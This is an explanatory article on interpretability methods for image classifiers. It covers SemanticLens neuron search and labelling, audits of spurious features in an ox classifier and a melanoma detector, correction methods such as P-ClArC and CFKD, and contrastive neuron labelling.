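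Cropping the pictures to the part that a unit responds to helps with the Ferrari, because the tag then fills most of the image. It doesn't help with a feature that CLIP has never learned to represent. Finding out whether the first model used a feature also requires examining that model itself, through relevance scores or by switching units off.

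## Placing an image classifier's neurons in CLIP's embedding space

SemanticLens gives every neuron in a classifier a position in the embedding space of a second model, usually a version of CLIP. A user can then type "watermark" and get a list of the neurons whose reference examples are closest to that word. Achtibat and colleagues had to find the watermark filter in VGG-16 by first noticing a watermark in a photograph and then looking through the filters that were relevant in that region.

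Dreyer and colleagues demonstrate the method mainly on ResNet50v2, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Its last block has 2,048 channels, each of which they call a neuron. For the second model, they mostly use Mobile-CLIP, a small, recent version of CLIP.

### Turning a neuron into a vector

The procedure for each neuron has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a set of pictures and keep the 30 with the highest activation, averaged over all positions in the channel.
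2. Compute a CRP heatmap for the neuron on each picture, and crop the picture to include every pixel with more than 1% of the heatmap's highest value.
3. Feed each crop to the second model, which returns an embedding.
4. Average the 30 embeddings.

As a formula, the vector for neuron k is:

ϑ_k = (1/n) × Σ_i F(x_i)

Here x_i is one of the n crops and F(x_i) is its embedding. Averaging reduces the influence of anything that appears in only a few crops. If only one of 30 crops contains a fence, that crop's embedding has a weight of 1/30 in the average.

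The crops still contain some background, and more of it than the masks Achtibat and colleagues used, because the threshold is 1% rather than 40%. Dreyer and colleagues black out irrelevant areas in the pictures they show to people, but not in those they embed, because the second model may not have learned to handle partly blackened images.

Relevance has a smaller role here than in RelMax. The method in the preprint selects pictures by activation and uses relevance only to crop them and to calculate how much each neuron contributed to a decision. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in August 2025. Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*, cites the published article and still describes the examples as highly activating image patches. The released software also selects by highest activation but offers RelMax as an option, according to *A package for mechanistic understanding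 and validation of large AI model*, its page on the Python software index PyPI.

The choice between ActMax and RelMax pictures could change what a search finds. The ActMax pictures for VGG-16's watermark filter show webs and whiskers, so their average embedding might be closer to "thin white lines" than to "watermark". The RelMax pictures, which show written characters, would probably have matched "watermark" better. Cropping can't fix this, because it only removes parts of pictures already selected by activation.

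### Searching and labelling with words

A search compares a query with every neuron's vector. The score for neuron k is:

a_k = s(p, ϑ_k) − s(p₀, ϑ_k)

Here s is cosine similarity, p is the embedding of the query and p₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The search returns the neurons with the highest scores. The query can be a text, a picture, or several of either. If there are several, p is the average of their embeddings.

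For text, Dreyer and colleagues insert the concept into templates such as "an image of a close up of …". The empty prompt is the same template with nothing filled in. Subtracting it removes similarity that comes from the template's own words. Two neurons with invented numbers show the effect:

| Neuron | Similarity to "watermark" | Similarity to the empty prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
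| B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Neuron A is a better match for "watermark" than neuron B. Neuron B's pictures have the higher raw similarity to "watermark", but they are almost as similar to a prompt with no content.

In ResNet50v2, a search for "person" returned neurons that Dreyer and colleagues describe as "hijab" and "dark skin". The network uses the "dark skin" neuron to recognise steel drums, and they flag this as a possible fairness problem. A search for "watermark" found neurons for watermarks and other text laid over pictures.

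A neuron ranking high in a search doesn't prove that the network has learned the concept, because some neuron always ranks first. For example, a search for "Hamburg" returned neurons for ships and harbours. Dreyer and colleagues present this as an abstract representation of the city, but a neuron for harbours in general would also closely match "Hamburg" in a network that had learned nothing about the city.

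Labelling uses the same score in the opposite direction, from neuron to concept. The user supplies a list of concepts, and each neuron gets the one with the highest score, or no label if that score is below a threshold. With a general list including colours, textures, animals and objects, and a threshold of 0.025, the most common labels in the last block were "dog" with 146 neurons, "insect" with 34, "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31. The high count for "dog" is plausible because ImageNet has over a hundred dog breed classes.

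SemanticLens requires someone to think of the search terms, write the list of concepts and examine the neurons that match nothing on it, but nobody has to annotate images. The project page's phrase "minimal human input" is therefore more accurate than Fraunhofer HHI's (2025) claim that the method works without human intervention.

### Comparing two networks

Vectors from different networks are comparable if the same second model produced them. To measure how much of network M's content also exists in network N, Dreyer and colleagues find the closest match in N for each neuron in M and average the similarities:

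S(M → N) = (1/|M|) × Σ_k max_j s(ϑ_k, ϑ_j)

Here k runs over the neurons of M, j runs over those of N, and |M| is the number of neurons in M. Suppose M has two neurons, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and N has one, with the vector (1, 0). The highest similarities for M's two neurons are 1 and 0, so S(M → N) is 0.5. S(N → M) is 1, because N's only neuron has an exact match in M.

ResNet50v2 was trained for 600 passes over the data, and an older ResNet50 for only 90. Both had neurons for birds, but the older network had more neurons that several classes shared. For instance, it used one neuron for both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with white, mop-like coats. ResNet50v2 had a neuron specific to the dog. Another ResNet50 neuron responded to a spotted texture and contributed to both the "burrito" and "German shorthaired pointer" classes.

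### Clarity and polysemanticity

The embeddings of the individual crops also show how uniform a neuron's examples are. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of crops:

clarity = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} s(v_i, v_j)

Here v_i is the embedding of crop i. Suppose a neuron has three crops with the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product.

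| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |

The average is 2.36 / 3, or about 0.79. A quicker formula gives the same result without comparing pairs:

clarity = n/(n − 1) × (‖v̄‖² − 1/n)

Here v̄ is the average of the embeddings after each is scaled to length 1, and ‖v̄‖ is its length. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter. In the example, v̄ is (0.8, 0.467) and its squared length is 0.858, so clarity is 1.5 × (0.858 − 0.333), again about 0.79. With 30 crops, this formula replaces 435 pairwise comparisons.

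To measure polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues use a clustering program to divide the crops into two groups. They add up the embeddings in each group and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. If the program puts (1, 0) in one group and the other two vectors in the second, the sums are (1, 0) and (1.4, 1.4). Their similarity is 0.71, so the polysemanticity is 0.29.

A further measure, redundancy, applies to a set of neurons. It is the average similarity between each neuron and the one closest to it.

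These measures let Dreyer and colleagues compare training methods without asking people to rate thousands of neurons. Adding a penalty for large activations during training raised the clarity of a ResNet34 from 45.0% to 60.2%, and lowered its polysemanticity from 91.5% to 67.0% and its redundancy from 84.4% to 44.8%. Three other networks also became clearer and less polysemantic, although redundancy rose slightly in one.

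A neuron with higher clarity isn't always easier to understand. Dreyer and colleagues point out that clarity is low for abstract concepts whose examples seem unrelated at first glance. For example, the "dots" channel in the bird classifier might have scored lower on clarity after Achtibat and colleagues added ImageNet pictures to the search, although the more varied examples made the dots easier to recognise.

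### What ResNet50v2 uses to recognise an ox

The most detailed example is the ImageNet class "Ox". Dreyer and colleagues wrote a list of concepts related to oxen, including body parts, breeds, farm work and landscapes. They used CRP to discard neurons that contributed little to "Ox", and grouped the rest by their labels. They then traced each group's relevance one block further down to see what contributed to it. Achtibat and colleagues had traced relevance in the same way for the "animal on branch" channel, but had to name the channels by hand.

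The resulting attribution graph included groups for horns and fur, but also a highly relevant "wheel" group, probably because many oxen in the pictures are pulling carts. The "long fur" neuron depended on "grass" in the block below, so Dreyer and colleagues concluded that it responds to long-furred animals on green grass, although its label mentions only the fur. No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which suggests that the network has no separate neurons for them.

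For some relevant neurons, nothing on the list was a better match than the empty prompt. The researchers looked at the pictures for these neurons and found three spurious features. For each feature, they also looked up other classes for which the neuron was highly relevant.

| Neuron | What its pictures showed | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 179 | Indian person | Butcher shop, scale, rickshaw |
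| 1569 | Palm tree | Thatch, bell cote, swimming trunks |
| 800 | Watermark | Lakeland terrier, bulletproof vest, safe |

These features often appear with oxen in ImageNet, for example in pictures of farmers ploughing a field. The watermark neuron also contributes to the class "safe". Achtibat and colleagues found the watermark filter in VGG-16 through the same class, so two different networks seem to have learned the same shortcut from the same dataset.

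The method automatically narrowed the search to a few relevant unlabelled neurons, but people had to identify what those neurons responded to. A user who looked only at the labelled neurons would have missed all three.

The preprint also gives the number 179, in the same block, to both the "long fur" neuron and the "Indian person" neuron. One of the numbers may be a misprint, since a neuron can't both match "long fur" and match nothing on the same list. If both numbers are correct, at least one of the descriptions is incomplete.

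### Testing the ox classifier on generated pictures

Once the researchers knew about these features, they wrote two new lists for an audit. The valid list contained concepts such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and the spurious list contained others such as "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person". Each relevant neuron then got two scores:

a_valid(k) = max_v [s(v, ϑ_k) − s(p₀, ϑ_k)]

a_spur(k) = max_u [s(u, ϑ_k) − s(p₀, ϑ_k)]

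Here v runs over the embeddings of the valid concepts and u over those of the spurious ones. Ideally, every relevant neuron would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. Several relevant neurons in ResNet50v2 instead matched palm trees, carts or Indian people.

To test whether these features could make the network predict "Ox", Dreyer and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures that contained them but were not meant to contain an ox. They compared the network's "Ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real photographs of oxen. They summarised the comparison as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

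The AUC was above 0.98 with only one of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, so the network almost always gave the real ox the higher score. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, meaning the picture without an ox had the higher score in about 9% of comparisons. "Ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of these pictures.

A neuron can therefore be relevant to a class without being able to trigger it by itself. None of the three features often confused the network on its own, but their effects added up. An audit that tested them one at a time would have made the network look safer than it was.

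The comparison with VGG-16 makes this result more convincing, because the neurons' positions in the embedding space correctly indicated which network would respond more to palm trees. The audit had found a palm tree neuron for "Ox" in ResNet50v2 but not in VGG-16. When the generated pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, ResNet50v2 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16. When a savanna replaced the palm trees, the AUC was below 0.9 for both networks.

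However, an image generator trained on pictures of ox carts might add an animal or something resembling one, which would also raise the "Ox" score. Photographs of the same scenes with and without an ox would be a stronger test.

### Auditing 26 more classes

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the audit for 26 other ImageNet classes, including "red fox" and "screwdriver". They listed roughly 15 valid concepts for each class and compared them with the most relevant neurons in ResNet50v2's last block. The network did not rely on valid concepts alone for any class. For example, it used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers and African American people to recognise steel drums.

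This is good evidence that the ox was not an unusual case, but not that all 26 classes have serious faults, because the generated pictures tested only "Ox". For the other classes, the audit shows that certain neurons are relevant and what their examples look like, but not, for example, how often the classifier would predict "shovel" for a picture of snow with no shovel in it. As the ox tests showed, a spurious feature can be relevant without having much effect on its own.

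Which concepts count as valid also depends on who writes the lists. Snow was a background feature for the shovel, but the list of valid concepts for the red fox included "Running through snow" and "Camouflaged in grass". A neuron for snowy scenes could therefore count in the network's favour for the red fox and against it for the shovel. A low score can also mean that the list is incomplete or that the neuron is polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues often found polysemantic neurons in VGG-16.

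### Does embedding similarity match human judgement?

All these results assume that two pictures with similar embeddings also look similar to people. Dreyer and colleagues tested this with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They report recruiting over 218 participants. They collected 306 sets of answers across the three parts of the study and kept the 218 that passed their quality checks.

| Measure | Task | Sets of answers kept |
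|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Find the odd one out among three groups of pictures | 59 of 108 |
| Clarity | Rate how easy a group's common theme is to understand, and choose the clearer of two groups | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | Say whether a group has one theme, two, three or more, or none | 85 of 108 |

In the similarity task, participants saw three groups of ten examples, two groups for one neuron and one for another. They picked the group that didn't belong, then stated their confidence and rated how similar it was to the others. They were right 85.6% of the time. Pairing the two groups with the most similar embeddings and picking the third gave the right answer over 97% of the time.

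All three measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variation, so the measures are useful for ranking many neurons but can be wrong about an individual one.

The researchers' filtering of the similarity data may have improved the results. They removed participants who found the odd one out less than 55% of the time, which is reasonable because crowd workers have an incentive to rush. But they also expected people to be less confident when the groups looked similar, and removed participants whose answers didn't follow this pattern closely enough. This second filter could exclude careful people who judged similarity differently. In total, the researchers removed almost half of the answers in this part of the study.

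The researchers tested four options for the second model: DINOv2, which works only with images, and three versions of CLIP. Newer and more capable versions of CLIP matched human judgments more closely. Averaging each group's embeddings before comparing them worked better than comparing individual pictures, which supports the averaging step in SemanticLens. Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance made little difference.

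The study supports embeddings as a measure of similarity, but it didn't include pixel distance as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much better they are than pixels. The stripe example gives a reason to expect a large difference but doesn't measure it. The odd-one-out task also used randomly chosen pairs of neurons, many of which were probably easy to tell apart. Distinguishing two neurons for similar dog breeds would be a harder test.

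### From similar pictures to matching words

The participants compared pictures with pictures. Search and labelling compare pictures with words, so they need separate evidence.

Dreyer and colleagues tested labels by generating 40 pictures for each possible label and measuring how strongly the pictures activated the neuron. They scaled the score so that the label with the weakest response gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. They compared SemanticLens with INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on five networks and three lists of labels. INVERT needs annotated pictures, while CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron's activations across a dataset with CLIP's estimates of which concepts each picture contains.

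On a list of objects, parts and attributes, SemanticLens had the highest score for four of the five networks, perhaps because cropping helps with small details such as a mug's handle, but CLIP-Dissect was better for all five on a broader list of 1,344 labels. SemanticLens's scores also depended more on the version of CLIP. With otherwise identical settings, its average score was 0.542 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.518 with OpenAI's original CLIP and 0.491 with a version trained on the public LAION dataset, while CLIP-Dissect's stayed between 0.576 and 0.586. The standard errors were about 0.03, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

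The score can also be high for a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all pets, pictures of dogs will activate it about as strongly as pictures of pets in general, so "dog" gets a high score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common scores for neuron labels fail simple checks for labels that are too narrow or too broad.

### Problems with using a second model

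Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that SemanticLens depends on what the second model has learned. If that model has seen few pictures of the relevant kind, or itself relies on spurious correlations, the descriptions of the neurons will be worse. They address this by choosing a model trained for the subject, as they did for skin cancer. If none exists, they suggest using the classifier's own embeddings, although these may be less well organised by meaning.

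A specialised model helps with unfamiliar pictures, but ordinary words can also cause errors. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 failure cases in CLIP models, including ambiguous words such as "crane" and text in images. The general label list for ResNet50v2 contains "mouse" twice, once as an animal and once as an object. The text encoder gives both the same embedding, so the method can't use the label to tell a rodent neuron from a computer mouse neuron. A user who notices the problem can fix it by using more specific labels, such as "computer mouse".

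Errors that the two models share are harder to notice. If the second model also associates Indian farmers with oxen, it might place a neuron for such farmers close to "ox", and the neuron could pass an audit as valid. Repeating the audit with a differently trained second model would expose some of these errors, but not those that both second models learned from similar internet data.

Averaging causes a different problem for polysemantic neurons. Suppose half of a neuron's crops show cat faces, with the embedding (1, 0), and the other half show car fronts, with the embedding (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of only 0.71 to either concept. An unrelated concept with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.99 and be chosen as the label, although none of the crops show it. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an accidental match like this is less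 likely, but the neuron may still rank too low in a search for "cat face".

The polysemanticity measure would detect this case, because the two groups have a similarity of 0, which gives the neuron a score of 1. A user could then label each group separately. Dreyer and colleagues also suggest replacing the neurons with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, which tend to mix fewer concepts, or giving more weight to the crops with the highest activations. Neither change helps if the neuron responds to another concept that doesn't appear in its top 30 pictures.

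The top pictures can also mislead when they share something that the neuron doesn't respond to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, warns that SemanticLens can inherit such spurious correlations from its examples. Cropping removes an irrelevant object only if it is far enough from the relevant one.

Even with an accurate embedding, two neurons with similar meanings may do different things in the network. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The stripes are close in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them as evidence for different classes. This happened with the button filters in VGG-16, where round buttons counted towards a remote control and against a laptop.

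High redundancy alone therefore doesn't justify removing a neuron. Before pruning one of two similar neurons, a user should compare their relevance for each class and switch each one off to see which predictions change.

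## Auditing and repairing a melanoma detector

Dreyer and colleagues checked a melanoma detector against a rule that dermatologists use, and found neurons that responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They then tried to repair the network in two ways, by deleting these neurons and by retraining it.

The detector is a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions). The researchers merged all diagnoses except melanoma into one class called "other".

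### From the ABCDE rule to a list of concepts

The ABCDE rule names five warning signs of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues turned each one into phrases that a text encoder can process.

| Warning sign | Some of the phrases |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | "asymmetric lesion", "atypical pigment network" |
| Border | "ragged border", "notched border" |
| Colour | "blue-white veil", "multicolored" |
| Diameter | "large lesion", "larger than 6mm" |
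| Evolving | "growing", "bleeding", "crusty surface" |

The researchers added phrases such as "regular border" and "uniform color" for harmless lesions and other skin diseases. Their list of spurious concepts came from earlier studies of skin lesion images and included hairs, plasters, red skin, rulers, dark corners and ink markings.

Parts of the rule are hard to check in a photograph. One picture can't show that a lesion has changed, so the list uses visible signs such as bleeding or a crust. A picture resized to 224 by 224 pixels doesn't show a lesion's size in millimetres unless something in it gives the scale, so a neuron that matches "large lesion" may be responding to lesions that fill much of the frame.

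The valid and spurious lists also contain similar phrases. "Blue color" counts as a sign of melanoma and "blue coloured band-aid or patch" as spurious, so a small error in the embeddings could cause a neuron that detects band-aids to be labelled valid. To reduce such errors, the researchers used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They averaged 20 image crops per neuron instead of the usual 30, because the test set has only 2,533 images.

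### Rulers, plasters and red skin

The audit found neurons for several valid concepts, including blue-white veils and irregular streaks for melanoma and regular borders for harmless lesions. It also found neurons for spurious ones:

| Neuron | Label | Diagnosis it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 403 | Measurement scale bar | Melanoma, slightly more than "other" |
| 508 | Blue band-aid | "Other", strongly |
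| 272 | Red skin | "Other", strongly |

These links probably reflect how doctors took the photographs. Pahde and colleagues note that in ISIC 2019, colourful plasters tend to appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin markings near malignant ones. The plaster neuron is more dangerous because a plaster next to a melanoma could make the network miss the cancer.

Dreyer and colleagues measured each neuron's importance by its highest relevance on any test image. This measures how much a neuron can matter but not how often it does, so the small difference for the scale bar could come from a single image.

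### Two repairs

For the first repair, the researchers pruned every neuron they had labelled as spurious, 40 of the 512 in the layer, and did not retrain the network.

For the second, they looked through the images that most activated those neurons and removed from the training data any that contained artefacts. They then retrained the network while pasting handmade artefacts onto random training images. A plaster that is equally likely to appear on any lesion does not help predict the diagnosis, so relying on it does not make the network more accurate.

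Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without artefacts. For melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues report the gain from the two repairs jointly, as a rise from 71.4% to 72.8%. This small gain would amount to about 35 more correct answers even if all 2,533 test images showed melanoma, and the real number must be much lower.

Clean images also can't show whether a network still depends on artefacts. The real pictures with artefacts were of limited use too, because none of the test images with red skin or a band-aid showed a melanoma. The researchers therefore added artefacts to clean test images. For rulers and plasters, they cut the object out of one picture and blended it into another:

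new image = D × (1 − M) + A × M

Here D is the clean picture, A is the picture with the artefact, and M is a mask with values near 1 on the artefact and near 0 elsewhere. For red skin, they mixed 70% of each pixel's colour with 30% of a fixed pinkish red. A brown pixel with red, green and blue values of 150, 100 and 80 becomes 174, 108 and 101.

Pruning reduced the sensitivity to artefacts only slightly. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity, and it did so for all three artefacts. The test may favour retraining somewhat, since the retrained network had been trained on images with pasted artefacts.

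Neuron 272 used red skin as evidence for "other", so adding red should have made "other" more likely. Surprisingly, in the red test the pruned network instead classified many more harmless lesions as melanoma. The tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it, and colour is one of the warning signs of melanoma, so the network may have reacted to the lesion's new colour. The test shows that the network is sensitive to redness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of red skin.

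### Why deleting the neurons was not enough

The most likely explanation is that information about the artefacts also reached the output through neurons that nobody had labelled as spurious. Suppose a plaster adds 3 to the activation of the "band-aid" neuron and 0.1 to each of 60 others, and all 61 neurons support "other" with a weight of 1. The plaster then adds 3 + 60 × 0.1 = 9 to the score, and deleting the "band-aid" neuron still leaves 6.

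The labels would not reveal those 60 neurons, because a label describes the images that activate a neuron most, and each of these neurons would respond more strongly to something other than plasters. Finding one neuron that responds to plasters therefore doesn't show that the network's information about plasters is confined to that neuron.

Because neurons can be redundant or polysemantic, Pahde and colleagues recommend representing a concept by a direction instead of a single neuron. A small example with invented numbers shows the difference:

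| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with streaks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lesion with dots | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruler | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Neither neuron identifies the ruler, because each responds more strongly to a feature of the lesion. Their sum does identify it.

Pahde and colleagues found such directions in real networks by training a simple linear classifier on the activations for pictures with and without the artefact. They compared these directions with the best single neuron for each artefact in VGG-16 and ResNet50. The artefacts included band-aids and rulers from ISIC 2019. The directions were generally better at ranking pictures with the artefact above those without it, and they also identified pictures with rulers that had not been labelled as such. This supports the explanation for the failed pruning, although the experiment tested how well artefacts can be detected,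 not whether their influence can be removed.

A method called Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) uses a direction for the repair itself. It changes a picture's activations a to:

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Here v is the artefact's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation vector for pictures without the artefact. In the example, v gives A and B equal weight and z is (1.5, 1.5). The formula subtracts 0.5 from each of the ruler's values, so their sum falls to 3, the same as for the other two pictures, whose values don't change. Deleting both neurons would have removed the streaks and dots along with the ruler.

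But a lesion with both streaks and dots might have the activations (3, 3). The formula would reduce these to (1.5, 1.5), the same values it produces for the ruler, and the network would lose evidence of melanoma. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". They warn that a melanoma detector may represent suspicious colours in a lesion together with natural variations in skin tone, so suppressing one could affect the other.

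The choice of layer may matter as well. In experiments by Delzer and Bender where the spurious feature was background brightness, P-ClArC worked best right after the first convolutional layer. Redness is a similarly simple feature. The network may already have mixed redness into many other features by the late layer that Dreyer and colleagues pruned. Repeating the repair at several depths would test this.

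### Comparing five ways to correct a network

Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study in April 2026 that compares five corrections. Three of them use explanations:

- P-ClArC removes the artefact's direction, as above. In this study, the researchers also retrained the later layers briefly.
- Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone. It retrains the network with a penalty that grows when a change along the artefact's direction would alter the output.
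- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits a picture just enough to change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.

The other two methods don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set where each class has as many pictures with the spurious feature as without it. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the kinds of picture the network gets wrong most.

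The study used five datasets. One consisted of synthetic squares, and two used portraits of celebrities, with a watermark or the person's gender as the spurious feature. The other two were medical. In tissue images for detecting breast cancer metastases, the colour cast reveals which hospital an image came from, and in images of ovarian follicles, size correlates with the stage of growth. Apart from the follicles, each dataset came in two versions, making nine set-ups. The spurious feature matched the class in 98% of the images in the symmetric version and was linked to only one of the two classes in the asymmetric version.

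These versions had just 1,000 pictures each for training and validation. A rare combination, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, appeared in 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures.

Ordinary accuracy is misleading on such data, because a network that uses only the spurious feature would be right 98% of the time in the symmetric version. Delzer and Bender therefore divided the pictures into four groups, by class and by spurious feature, and averaged the groups' accuracies. The same network would score 50% on this measure, because it would classify two groups correctly and two incorrectly.

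The table shows this score averaged over all nine set-ups and over just the three medical ones. The methods that need labels for the spurious feature had correct labels.

| Method | All set-ups (%) | Medical set-ups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 75.9 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 77.6 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 79.3 |

The explanation-based methods did better overall, and CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine set-ups. Their lead was much smaller on medical images, where CFKD was only 1.7 points ahead of Group DRO. CFKD brought no improvement on the asymmetric version of the tissue images, while DFR raised the score from 75.4% to 81.8%. The researchers could not work out why CFKD failed, partly because judging its edited tissue images takes expert knowledge.

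CFKD resembles retraining the melanoma detector, since both add altered pictures to the training data. P-ClArC is closer to pruning, because it suppresses part of the network's internal activity. In both studies, changing the data worked better on the whole, but it also takes more computation. CFKD needed the most of the five methods, while P-ClArC usually took a minute or two once the researchers had chosen its settings.

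The comparison has some weaknesses. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. The teacher in the experiments was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a real project may not have such a teacher. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures that the network had mostly memorised, although DFR's inventors recommend keeping separate ones. All the networks were ResNet-18s with one known spurious feature, so the ranking might differ for a detector that relies on rulers, plasters and red skin at once.

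The scores of every method except CFKD also depend on labels showing which pictures contain the spurious feature, and few real datasets have them. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which groups decisions by their relevance, but got usable ones in only five of the nine set-ups. In one of those five, just 20% of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. Such errors can make a correction harmful. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC scored 79.8% with the correct labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

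## A carton neuron mislabelled as a cat neuron

The researchers who pruned the melanoma detector chose neurons by their labels, so a wrong label could have led them to delete the wrong neuron. SemanticLens can produce a wrong label even when every step works as intended. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, and many cartons in the dataset contain a cat. The pictures that activate the neuron most then tend to show both, and if the cats are more prominent than the cartons, the average embedding may lie closer to "cat" than to "carton".

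In a simplified embedding space, let "carton" be (1, 0), "cat" be (0, 1) and a photograph of a cat in a carton be (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so their cosine similarities are dot products. The photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to "carton" and 0.8 to "cat", so the neuron gets the label "cat". Averaging more photographs of this kind doesn't help, because the cat is in all of them. Cropping doesn't help much either when the cat is inside the carton.

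Bouanani and colleagues use this example to introduce Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), an April 2026 extension of SemanticLens. Besides the pictures that activate a neuron most, CSP uses similar pictures that barely activate it. If pictures of cats without cartons leave the neuron inactive, "cat" is probably the wrong label.

### Where contrast images come from

The idea comes from FALCON, a method that Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (2023). FALCON crops a unit's top images, uses CLIP to find the closest captions in a collection of about 400 million, and ranks the words in those captions. For one unit, the top words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "Komondor" and "corded".

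FALCON then searched for images that match the top ones in the network's other features but activate this unit only weakly. The captions for these images also contained "white" and "dog", so FALCON discarded both words. The remaining four describe the Komondor's unusual coat.

FALCON either keeps or discards each word, and Bouanani and colleagues object that a word can be partly relevant. FALCON also explains few individual units. Kalibhat and colleagues required more than ten strongly activating images per unit. Only about 20% of units met this requirement, and some of those still had no recognisable theme. They found that pairs and groups of units were often easier to interpret.

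### Subtracting the cat

CSP works on embeddings instead of words, and it can label any single neuron for which suitable contrast images exist:

1. Find the pictures that activate the neuron most, usually 30.
2. For each one, find the picture with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the neuron less than average.
3. Subtract part of what the two embeddings share.
4. Add up the results, giving more weight to pictures with higher activations.
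5. Choose the label whose embedding has the largest dot product with this sum.

The third step uses the formula:

v = F(x⁺) − γ × [F(x⁺) · F(x⁻)] × F(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the top picture, x⁻ is its contrast image, and F gives an embedding of length 1. The dot product in square brackets measures how much of the contrast image's direction the top picture contains. The strength γ ranges from 0, which subtracts nothing, to 1, which removes that direction completely. P-ClArC similarly removes an artefact's direction from a network's activations, but CSP changes only the neuron's description.

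For the cat in the carton, suppose the contrast image shows only a cat and has the embedding (0, 1). The dot product is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With a strength of 0.5, the formula subtracts 0.5 × 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.4).

| Strength | Result | Match with "carton" | Match with "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | Cat |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Carton |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | Carton |

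The label changes at a strength of 0.25, where both matches are 0.6.

A real neuron with the same problem responded to spiders' webs. Nearly all the pictures that activated it most also contained a spider, and the older methods chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". The contrast images showed spiders and insects without webs, and CSP chose "spider web". One of the neuron's five strongest activations came from a picture of a web with no spider, which supports this label.

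### When subtraction removes the right concept

Full subtraction works in the carton example because the contrast image contains nothing related to the right concept. But for a neuron that responded to elephants, the contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat, and CSP at full strength labelled the neuron "elephant tree", which is a plant.

A similar calculation shows how this can happen. Let (1, 0) stand for animals and (0, 1) for plants. A photograph of an elephant with some trees behind it might be (0.96, 0.28), and a contrast image of another animal might be (1, 0). At full strength the result is (0, 0.28), which leaves only the trees. At half strength it is (0.48, 0.28), which is still closer to an animal than to a plant. With the real neuron, a strength of 0.5 gave the label "African elephant".

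A good label therefore depends on contrast images that lack the neuron's concept but share the distractions. Such images may not exist in a small or specialised dataset. CLIP also has to represent the difference between the two pictures; otherwise, full subtraction will leave little except accidental differences.

Contrast images can also suggest a label that is too broad. A neuron might respond to a cat in a carton but to neither alone. Contrast images of cats would then make CSP suppress "cat" and choose "carton". To tell this neuron from a carton neuron, someone has to check how it responds to empty cartons.

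### Testing a label with generated pictures

One way to run such a check is to generate the pictures. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a benchmark, which later labelling work such as *LINE* (2026) also uses. An image generator draws pictures of the label, and the benchmark compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control photographs. It reports two scores:

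- **AUC** is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does.
- **Mean activation difference** is the average activation on the generated pictures minus the average on the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

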